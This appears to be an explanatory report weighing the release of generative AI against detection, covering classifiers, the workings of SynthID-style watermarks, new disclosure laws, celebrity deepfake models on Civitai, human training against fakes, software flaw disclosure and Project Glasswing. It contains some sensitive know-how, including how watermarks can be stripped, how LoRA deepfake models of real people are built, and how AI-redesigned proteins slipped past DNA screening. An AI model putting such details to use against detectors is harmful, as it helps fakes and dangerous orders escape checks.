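The difference in scope probably explains much of the gap between the two classifiers. OpenAI trained the text classifier on output from many companies' models, but the image classifier only had to recognize images from one of OpenAI's own models. Generated text is also harder to detect, and the test sets had little in common. Still, developers' advantage in detection seems to be in recognizing output from their own models, which leaves independent detectors to identify output from other models.

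OpenAI released its DALL-E 3 classifier to outsiders about eight months after the generator, and only research laboratories and journalism nonprofits that applied could get it. The classifier had worked in internal tests by October, so the delay was a matter of policy. In the case study, OpenAI said it worried that policymakers and the public would trust any such tool too much, and noted that the Partnership on AI's framework, which the case study applied, did not say who should have access.

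Meta took a different approach in June 2023 with Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. It published audio samples and a paper describing a classifier that could tell Voicebox's speech from authentic recordings, but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. Other researchers learned that such a generator was possible and how one might detect it, without fraudsters getting a model they could run. However, a detector for a generator the public doesn't have catches no fakes in circulation unless it also works on speech from other voice cloners.

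Some companies that make generators now also offer detectors for other companies' output. Google's Content Detection API, a paid service for businesses that InfoQ (2026) described in May, looks for noise patterns and other traces left by popular generators as well as Google's own. Nvidia followed in July with a general video detector. Its accuracy is up to 92% on uncompressed video and about 82% after 50% compression, according to company figures reported by Antipov (2026). The European Broadcasting Union tried a demo of the detector, with mixed results (EBU, 2026). These products face the same difficulty with new generators as any other trained detector.

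### How a watermark works

Ordinary detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so somebody has to study its output before building one. A *watermark* is a hidden trace that the generator's maker adds on purpose.

A language model normally draws each next word at random from its predictions. In a simplified version of the watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, the program draws two words instead. It uses a secret key and the few preceding words to assign a 0 or a 1 to every word in the vocabulary, then keeps whichever of its two words has a 1. If both have the same digit, it picks either. The digits change at each position, so readers don't see the same words favored throughout. Anyone with the key can work out the digits again for a finished passage and check whether it has more ones than ordinary text would.

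People who don't know the key will hit a 1 about half the time. In marked text the share is higher. When the program draws two different words, the chance that at least one has a 1 is ¾. When it draws the same word twice, the chance is ½. If *c* is the probability of drawing the same word twice, the expected share of ones is

¾ × (1 − c) + ½ × c = ¾ − c/4.

Suppose the model always offers three words with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Then *c* is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and the share of ones is 0.615. A marked text of 400 words has about 246 ones, and a human text of the same length has about 200, give or take 10. An operator who flags every text with at least 231 ones would catch about 94% of marked texts and wrongly flag roughly one human text in 1,000.

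The operator can calculate that false positive rate in advance, without testing on authentic material, because a person's words match the mark only by chance. When the next word is nearly certain, *c* is close to 1 and the share falls to about ½, so predictable text such as a list of prime numbers cannot carry a mark.

A checker needs only the passage and the key to read a watermark, not the model's weights, samples of its output or a description of its design. A company could therefore watermark a generator it had never announced, and a checker could recognize the output on the first day.

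A watermark in an image or audio file is a faint pattern that software adds to the pixels or the audio frequencies, and matching software reads it. Google DeepMind has reported that a version of its image watermark for other companies had a true positive rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even under the worst of the alterations it tried. The next best method reached 83.37%. If 1% of images were synthetic and all of them carried the watermark, about 91% of the flags would be right, compared with fewer than 2% for B-Free on images from X. The watermark figures come from Google's own tests, and the comparison assumes that every maker cooperates. Editing can destroy a watermark, a maker can leave it out, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can often switch it off.

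### SynthID from 2023 to 2026

The most widely used watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. According to PPC Land, a site that covers the advertising industry, DeepMind announced it on August 29, 2023, for a limited group of cloud customers using the image generator Imagen, and extended it to text and video in May 2024. By May 2025 Google had watermarked more than 10 billion items. That month it opened SynthID Detector, a site that checks for the watermark, to selected journalists and researchers.

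On November 20, 2025, Google began letting ordinary users upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it (*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Google had by then been marking images for nearly 27 months without giving the public a way to check them. The detection technology was ready on the first day of marking, and Google decided who could use it, much as OpenAI did with its DALL-E 3 classifier.

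Checkers were also confined to one company's products at first. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that OpenAI would add the SynthID watermark to its images, and previewed a public tool to check for it. The tool also reads Content Credentials, a signed record in a file of which program made it. OpenAI said the record holds more information than the watermark but is easier to lose, for example in a screenshot. In July OpenAI extended the watermark to audio. But Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, pointed out that Gemini recognized only marks from Google's tools and OpenAI's site recognized only marks from OpenAI's, so a journalist had to know which company's checker to use.

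Google opened SynthID Detector to everyone on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It accepts images, video and audio, and recognizes output from Google and its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. These four companies have quite different generators but can share one checker, which is good evidence that reading a watermark requires no knowledge of the generator behind it.

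The four companies make some of the most popular generators but far from all. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, uploaded an image made with Grok, and the site reported that a SynthID partner was unlikely to have made it but another company might have. A careless reader could mistake that result for proof that the image was real. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes the site's own description, "This is not a general AI detector". Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks, so a platform could not use the site to screen its uploads.

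### Detection as a condition of release

If developers can build a detector before releasing a generator, governments could require them to. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed this in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*. An organization developing a general-purpose generator for public use would first have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect its output. It would also have to give the public a tool for checking whether the model made all or part of any item.

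In 2019, the Grover team and Salesforce published generators partly so that others could develop detectors, which left outsiders to do the work and accept the delay. Under the rule that Knott and colleagues proposed, the developer would do the work, and the public would have a detector on the day of release. The developer could use a watermark, but a company that runs its model only on its own servers could instead keep a record of everything it generates and compare new items with that.

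The effect of requiring a reliable detector before release depends largely on how "reliable" is defined. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 would have met a loose standard but not the one OpenAI thought necessary. ChatGPT might not have met even the loose standard in November 2022, given how poorly OpenAI's classifier performed the following January. A strict standard would have delayed the most popular AI product of its time, and whether that counts for or against the rule depends on how much harm one thinks undetected text has done. The rule also works only on developers who obey it. Its supporters can answer that most people who make fakes use whatever is popular and easy, and that governments can regulate popular services.

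Two laws now contain weaker versions of the idea. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also commit to providing a detector. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted 82 signatories to the relevant section. Google announced its signature in July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

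California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, after the legislature postponed it from January. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that recognizes images, video and audio, but not text, from their own systems. Neither law includes the central requirement of the 2023 proposal, that a developer prove before release that its detector works.

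The laws have probably shortened the wait for public tools. Meta and TikTok both opened checkers in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI said in October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Meta also cited the American midterm elections, so the deadlines were not the only pressure. Its checker arrived at about the same time as its new image generator, Muse Image, but Reuters found in July that the checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

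Compliance has been patchy. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers after the laws took effect and ran 243 tests. Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's tool identified every image from that company's own generator.

In January 2027, California will extend its rules to sites that host generators for download, barring them from knowingly offering a system that does not mark its output. This is the first attempt in either law to reach open-weight models through the sites that distribute them.

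## What do attackers and the public gain from the same release?

The wait for a working detector matters only if people misuse the generator in the meantime. The amount of misuse also bears on the fourth premise, that attackers gain less from a publication than defenders do. Attackers rarely identify themselves, but researchers have counted misleading posts on a social network and altered generators on download sites, and both counts rose around major releases. The public may also gain from a release. Advocates of publication often argue that people who have seen what a generator can do are harder to fool, and several research teams have tested parts of that claim.

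### Misleading posts after major launches

Chrysidis and colleagues, who tested detectors on images from X, also counted the Community Notes on misleading pictures and videos each month. Miscaptioned media made up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos, while AI-generated media made up 16% and 13%. The number of notes on edited media stayed fairly level, while the number on AI-generated media rose, with the fastest recent growth in video.

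The jumps often coincided with launches. Jumps for images came when OpenAI gave free users access to DALL-E 3 in August 2024 and GPT-4o's image generator in April 2025, and when Google released Gemini 3 Pro Image. Jumps for video came after the releases of Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1.

Chrysidis and colleagues rightly claim only a correlation, since they counted notes rather than fakes. A launch fills the news with talk of AI images, so volunteers may look harder and find more fakes even if the number in circulation hasn't changed. A fake that fools every reader gets no note, so a better generator could lower the count. Elections and wars also bring waves of false pictures, and launches are now so frequent that almost any jump in notes will fall close to one. Growth in the number of note-writers on X is a less likely explanation, because notes on edited pictures should then have risen too.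 Researchers could run a better test by finding a generator that reached some countries months before others and comparing posts from the two groups.

Even if the launches did cause the jumps, that would be weak evidence about the effects of publishing model weights, because all five products are commercial services that people use through a company's website or app.

AI-generated posts also attracted more attention than other misleading posts. They were on average 1.56 times as common among the 1% of image posts with the most engagement each month as in the whole collection. The first note correcting them took a median of 11.7 hours to appear, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. But readers rated 81% of the notes on AI-generated videos helpful, compared with 71% of those on miscaptioned videos.

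### Which tools do attackers use?

The notes are a poor guide to which generators people used. Grok is the AI system named most often in notes on images, with 47% of mentions, but many of these are links to Grok's answers about whether a picture was fake. Sora accounts for 37% of mentions in notes on videos, and these probably do identify the source, since Sora only generates videos. But Sora's videos carry a visible logo that makes them easy to recognize, while a clip made with an open model on somebody's own computer usually has none.

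Evidence on fraud and influence operations is likely to have the same bias. A company that runs its own generator can see what users ask for and can investigate and report misuse, but no one can monitor requests to a model on a private machine in the same way. Reported cases will therefore tend to overrepresent commercial tools, whichever tools criminals prefer.

The evidence on open models is much firmer for one kind of misuse, deepfakes of real people, because the sites where people share the models count downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai, a website where hobbyists post adapted versions of image generators. The study found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

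About 80% of the models were made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of retraining a generator. A layer of the generator stores its weights in a large table of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted layer then uses

W + B × A.

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,000, they hold 32,000 in total, so the hobbyist trains about 3% as many. Guides on Civitai suggest using 20 to 30 photographs of the person, and one video tutorial claims to produce a result in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The method requires W, so users of a closed service can't do this unless the company offers it.

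Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 imitated women. Many of the women were actors or musicians, but one subject elsewhere in the collection had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai prohibited showing real people in a suggestive context, yet 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy". Another analysis of the site, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, covers more than 230,000 models and 40 million images and describes a disproportionate rise in sexual content.

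Only 2,804 people had uploaded the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Open weights thus help people well below the Goldilocks zone, who could not adapt a generator themselves, because a few skilled hobbyists adapt one and share the finished tool.

### What did one release add?

Uploads of models that imitate celebrities jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open image generator. Hawkins and colleagues hand-sorted 15,349 variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion on Civitai and Hugging Face. The table shows how many were meant to imitate identifiable people.

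| Original generator | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

By December 2024, 44% of the new LoRA variants of Flux on Civitai imitated real people. Flux had been out for about five months when the study ended, and the sample already included more of these variants for Flux than for Stable Diffusion, which had been out for more than two years.

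The causal case is stronger here than for the posts on X, since nobody can make a variant of Flux without Flux. But some of these hobbyists would have adapted Stable Diffusion instead, so the release did not add all 1,271 models. The comparison between generators is also rough, because Hawkins and colleagues found the variants by searching for the generator's name in the title, which would miss a model named only after an actress. Their sample therefore includes only about 2,000 of the imitations, a small fraction of the celebrity models on Civitai.

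The difference between Hugging Face and Civitai suggests that hosts have some influence. Hugging Face prohibits publishing content without the consent of the people it shows, whereas Civitai's rules at the time covered the pictures on the site but did not clearly prohibit the models. Civitai has since updated its policy, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. A site can stop offering a model but cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

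Park and Owens' experiments suggest that when thousands of variants already exist, adding another barely improves detectors. But for someone who wants pictures of a particular woman, the variant that imitates her is more useful than all the others.

A detector would not help that woman much, because a sexual image humiliates its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar effect in politics. In one experiment, viewers saw a moderate Dutch politician, Sybrand Buma, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. The fakes hurt their targets' reputations even among viewers who recognized them as fakes.

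### Should detectors be public?

Publishing a detector can help attackers too, because they can learn from it which fakes get caught. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that a detector becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible. They consulted ten specialists from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, and described five levels of openness.

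| What the developer does | What outsiders can do | Who can probably evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the trained detector | Run and study it | Any determined attacker |
| Lets anyone submit items without limit | See its verdicts | Any determined attacker, eventually |
| Publishes the method but not the trained weights | Rebuild it, given the data and skill | Mainly attackers with their own researchers |
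| Lets approved users submit a limited number of items | Share in the results | Mainly a state that can steal an approved user's access |
| Keeps it private | Nothing | Nobody on purpose, but it still misses unfamiliar fakes |

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a middle course they call "goldilocks exposure". If developers share too little, fewer people work on detection and most defenders never get the best tools. Under their proposal, a few trusted organizations would hold the strongest detectors. Journalists and activists would use weaker ones through nonprofit groups that vet their members, and could refer potentially harmful items to someone with a better tool. OpenAI's restricted release of its DALL-E 3 detector came close to this arrangement.

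Even when a detector is closely guarded, attackers can learn something whenever its owner acts on a result. If a platform immediately labels a post as fake, the uploader knows which fake was detected. The uploader learns less if the platform waits or publishes only overall statistics, but readers then have less reason to believe its unexplained claims that content is fake.

The main drawback of restricted access is that it excludes people. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that newsrooms in poorer countries could have little access unless somebody pays for vetting and training there. Some people would accept this if the alternative were detectors that don't work for anyone.

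Secrecy also does not improve a weak detector. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, the entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made was right about 83% of the time. On videos from real users, it was right 57% of the time and ranked 905th, although nobody had made those videos to evade it. Outsiders can find such weaknesses only if they can test the detector, as Xu and colleagues did with file formats, so a bank that buys a secret product has no such check.

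Leibowicz and colleagues supported their case with expert opinion and invented characters, such as a propagandist and a school bully, and did not measure how much faster a public detector fails. Their argument is strongest for detectors that platforms or banks rely on, and weaker for a research prototype that nobody uses to block anything. It also weakens the case for publishing generators, because if defenders must restrict the detector to keep it working, some people will be left unprotected from a generator that anyone can use.

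### Can people learn to spot fakes?

People can learn from a demonstration that a capability exists, or they can learn to recognize the signs of its output. Most people already believe they know the signs. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that researchers at two Australian universities consider this confidence outdated. Even people with exceptional face-recognition skills were fooled by AI faces.

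Teaching people to look for errors such as misshapen ears or misaligned teeth has had modest results. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared people who are unusually good at recognizing faces with ordinary participants. Without training, the super-recognizers performed at about chance and the ordinary participants below it, because AI faces often look more real than real ones. After a brief lesson on common errors, new groups of super-recognizers and ordinary participants scored 64% and 51%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, so the lesson brought ordinary participants only up to the level of guessing.

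*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS* in June, reports much better results from having people judge the whole face. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Untrained people notice these differences but draw the wrong conclusion because they expect the fake to look odd. In the study, 45 participants rated faces for these six qualities after learning which faces were real, but weren't told how the qualities differed between real and AI faces. The training consisted of six blocks of 96 tasks, according to *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026).

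Before and after training, participants tried to pick the AI face out of three faces they had not seen before. Their average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. A control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out practice as the cause. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results with new participants, and the training worked just as well online.

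This is good evidence that people can learn the signs of one generator. But participants knew that one of the three faces was fake and only had to choose the likeliest, so the test is closer to an AUC than to a real decision. Someone looking at a single profile picture needs a threshold for calling it fake, and most profile pictures are authentic. Skill with faces also may not carry over to phone calls. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* concludes that recognizing AI faces and recognizing AI voices are not one general ability.

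### How long do the signs last?

All the AI faces in the training came from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator. Dawel, Mah and colleagues acknowledge in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that the clues may differ for other models, and that they don't yet know whether the benefits last. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* also lists both questions as future work.

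Signs that depend on errors do not last long. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. Dawel and colleagues suggest that their six qualities may last longer because a generator learns what faces have in common and so tends to produce average ones. That is plausible for invented faces but less so for the models on Civitai, since a good imitation of a distinctive person should be distinctive too. Developers may also make faces more varied simply to improve the pictures.

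People also take longer to retrain than detectors. Developers can retrain a detector once and distribute it to every user, but Dawel and colleagues' training takes each person about an hour. Repeating that several times a year as new generators appear would be impractical for the general public. Such training makes more sense for people who check identities for a living.

The training needed very little from the developer. Output samples were enough, and anyone can see plenty of StyleGAN faces on public websites.

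### What does a general warning do?

Most people will learn about fakes from the news rather than from a course. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020 that tested the effect of a general warning. In the first, about 1,400 Americans watched a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. In each group, half also read a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

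Participants then rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real recording. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the warning made people doubt both videos without helping them tell them apart.

The second experiment used an authentic clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. It included 1,925 people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14 points.

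A warning that makes viewers doubt all videos more, without helping them tell fake from real, would be like lowering a detector's cut-off for flagging fakes without improving its AUC. The damage is greatest where fakes are rare. If one political video in 100 is fake and a warning makes an extra 10% of viewers doubt whatever they watch, 99% of the new doubts would be about authentic videos.

Ternovski and colleagues placed the warning directly above the video, which probably made it more powerful than a news report read a month earlier. They did not test how quickly the effect fades. They also point out that people hear such warnings repeatedly, which could strengthen the effect. Their result applies to alarming general statements, not to training. Participants in Dawel and colleagues' study got better at choosing the fake, which general suspicion alone could not have achieved.

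*Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, the security company Red Sky Alliance's summary of another experiment, reports that viewers were more likely to be convinced a video was fake by warnings about that particular video than by generic ones. The generic warnings did not reliably make people more skeptical, which contradicts Ternovski and colleagues. But many viewers who accepted that the video was fake still judged the person in it guilty.

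People can also protect themselves without judging whether the recording is real. For example, a firm can require its staff to call back before they send money. Such a rule will still work when the next voice generator comes out, so a warning is more useful when it tells people what to do.

### When real evidence looks fake

Widespread doubt also helps people who have been caught, because once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, the guilty can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the *liar's dividend*. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. That year the police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts found no sign of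 manipulation.

In five survey experiments, political scientists showed more than 15,000 American adults written or video reports of real scandals, then had some of them read the politician's claim that the story was false. These false denials raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

It is encouraging that the denial failed against video, but the experiments predate the video generators of 2025, and people may have trusted video more because convincing fakes were still rare. If that trust falls, the denial could start to work against recordings too. Better detectors would only partly solve the problem. A detector that misses many fakes cannot show that a recording is real, and neither can a watermark checker that finds no watermark.

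When the public already knows that a capability exists, another demonstration probably adds little useful warning and does little to help liars dismiss real evidence as fake. Both effects should be larger when the capability is new to people, though a few examples are enough to warn them.

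## Did telling defenders first work in software security and biology?

Many people who receive a public warning can't act on it. In software security and biology, people who discover a danger often first tell those who can fix it, then publish later. Software researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if the program's maker finishes one sooner. The delay gives users time to install the patch, but it also keeps them unaware of a flaw that attackers may already be using. Researchers have tried for more than 20 years to measure how disclosure affects users and attackers.

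### What happened after software flaws became public

Software vendors fix flaws faster once the flaws are public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT, an American organization that coordinates responses to computer security problems. On any given day, vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch for an unpatched flaw if it was public. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the average wait would be 100 days, and at 2.5% it would be 40 days.

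A graph of the team's data on the blog Shape of Code (2016) seems to contradict this. It shows publicly disclosed flaws going unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. But unlike Arora and colleagues' analysis, the graph doesn't account for severity. The two results can both be true if researchers tend to report the most serious flaws privately, since vendors hurry to fix those.

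Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They collected the data during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The table shows how attacks changed when a flaw's status changed, after subtracting the change in a comparison group over the same period.

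| Change in the flaw's status | Change in attacks per computer per day |
|---|---|
| Secret to published, without a patch | +0.74 |
| Published to patched | −0.48 |
| Secret to published, with a patch | +0.25 |

Publishing a flaw together with its patch thus led to roughly a third as many extra attacks as publishing it without one. The last figure is too imprecise to rule out no change. Attackers also seem to have learned from the patches, since the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days after when there was none.

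Some attackers already knew about flaws that were still secret. The decoys recorded attacks in 37 of 214 weekly observations of secret flaws (17%), compared with 57 of 2,025 observations of patched flaws (3%). The sample may overstate how often secret flaws were attacked, because the database included a secret flaw only if somebody later published it, and attacks are one way that flaws are discovered.

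The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. In one regression on the same data, patched flaws attracted 0.17 more attacks a day than published flaws without a patch. In another, which included the time since publication and patching, patching a known flaw was estimated to reduce attacks by about 31 a day, although the average flaw attracted fewer than one. The study is better evidence that patches inform attackers than of how many attacks disclosure causes.

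Later researchers had far more data. Ransbotham (2008), in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, analyzed 2.4 billion security alerts from 2006 and 2007, covering 960 client sites of the security company SecureWorks. Each alert meant that network traffic had matched the pattern of a known attack. He wanted to know whether restricting early news of a flaw helped. Two firms, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid researchers for flaws and shared the information with subscribers, while news of most other flaws reached everyone at once.

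Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws in the sample. They were as likely to eventually exploit a purchased flaw as any other, but during the first week the risk was only about a quarter as high. The first-week result rests on 39 early exploits and is significant only at the 10% level. Purchased flaws also produced about 28% fewer alerts, and that result is firmer. The published version of the research, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012), also reported a lower risk of exploitation overall.

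Ransbotham suspected that the restricted access did more good than the payments. He also found that the odds of exploitation were about three times as high when defenders had a signature (the pattern used to recognize an attack) on the day of disclosure. He took this as some evidence that attackers learn about flaws from signatures, much as fraudsters can learn from a public detector.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers announced publicly right away with flaws they first reported privately. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws began sooner and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that immediate public disclosure had also sped up countermeasures, and they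 declined to conclude that private reporting was better.

Full disclosure helped attackers most when there were many new flaws at once. Defenders have little spare capacity even in ordinary times. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, a later study found that attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months. Since then, AI has led to many new flaws every month.

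### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave defenders a head start with an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model so much better at hacking than earlier ones that a public release would be dangerous. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

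On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The first defenders had therefore had access for about two months before the public release.

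Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

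Anthropic itself ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows a less impressive outcome for maintainers. Openwall (2026), a security project, copied the May figures from the dashboard, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

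| Date | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Known to be patched | Share patched | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of open ones tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. Several maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, but the backlog kept growing.

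These totals allow a rough estimate of how much a two-month head start achieves. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61%, remained open 164 days later. If maintainers fix flaws at a steady rate and need *m* days on average, the share they have fixed after *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/m).

If maintainers fixed 39% of the flaws after 164 days, *m* is about 330 days. In 60 days, they would then fix about 17% of the flaws, while a company that needs two weeks on average would fix about 99%.

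The true figure for open source may be better, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. It also sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request, so some may not describe real flaws. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reports that Anthropic rated serious, though most of the 530 were still within the 90-day window.

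Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They needed a tool, permission to change the code and staff to check the result, but not the restricted model.

The effect of the restriction itself is therefore in dispute. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded from the public evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better the model was at finding them, because organizations had also started spending far more on the search. If that is right, Anthropic mainly withheld an improvement in exploiting flaws. Defenders with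 enough money might have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

Security experts have also questioned the quality of the findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, were false alarms at first. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got one minor bug, several false alarms and an issue his project considered insignificant. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its claims. Anthropic had already argued that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users, but withholding them makes the program hard for outsiders to audit.

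No one has measured the most important outcome, the number of successful attacks that the head start prevented. That would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found on their own. The 200 or so participants are also a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organizations that Anthropic estimates will probably need the most advanced security tools.

### When the news leaked first

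In October 2026, defenders lost part of their head start on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had audited PHP with models from OpenAI and Google and reported the flaws. Word leaked before PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on October 21, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

A PHP fix protects a server only after its operator installs it, and many feared that attackers using AI would be quicker. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

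So attackers needed at most five days after the patch to succeed against decoys. In the honeypots of 2002 and 2003, the first attempt came after 16 days on average. The five-day figure comes from one leaked flaw in famous software, while the 16-day figure is an average over many flaws, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to AI.

The leak also warned operators, and those who restricted their sites needed to know only that a danger existed. The same is true of the firm that requires staff to call back before sending money. But most websites cannot close for long, and a small business may not hear about an emergency until it is over.

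### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders in case a customer is trying to obtain a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat this screening. The Microsoft-led team included DNA companies and makers of the screening software. They used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening systems.

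The systems worked well on the natural sequences but were unreliable on the redesigned ones, and some missed a large share. The team kept the finding confidential while developers updated their software. After the update, the systems caught an average of about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to still work. Because nobody made the proteins, the team could only predict which variants would be harmful, and the original gap may have been less dangerous than it appeared.

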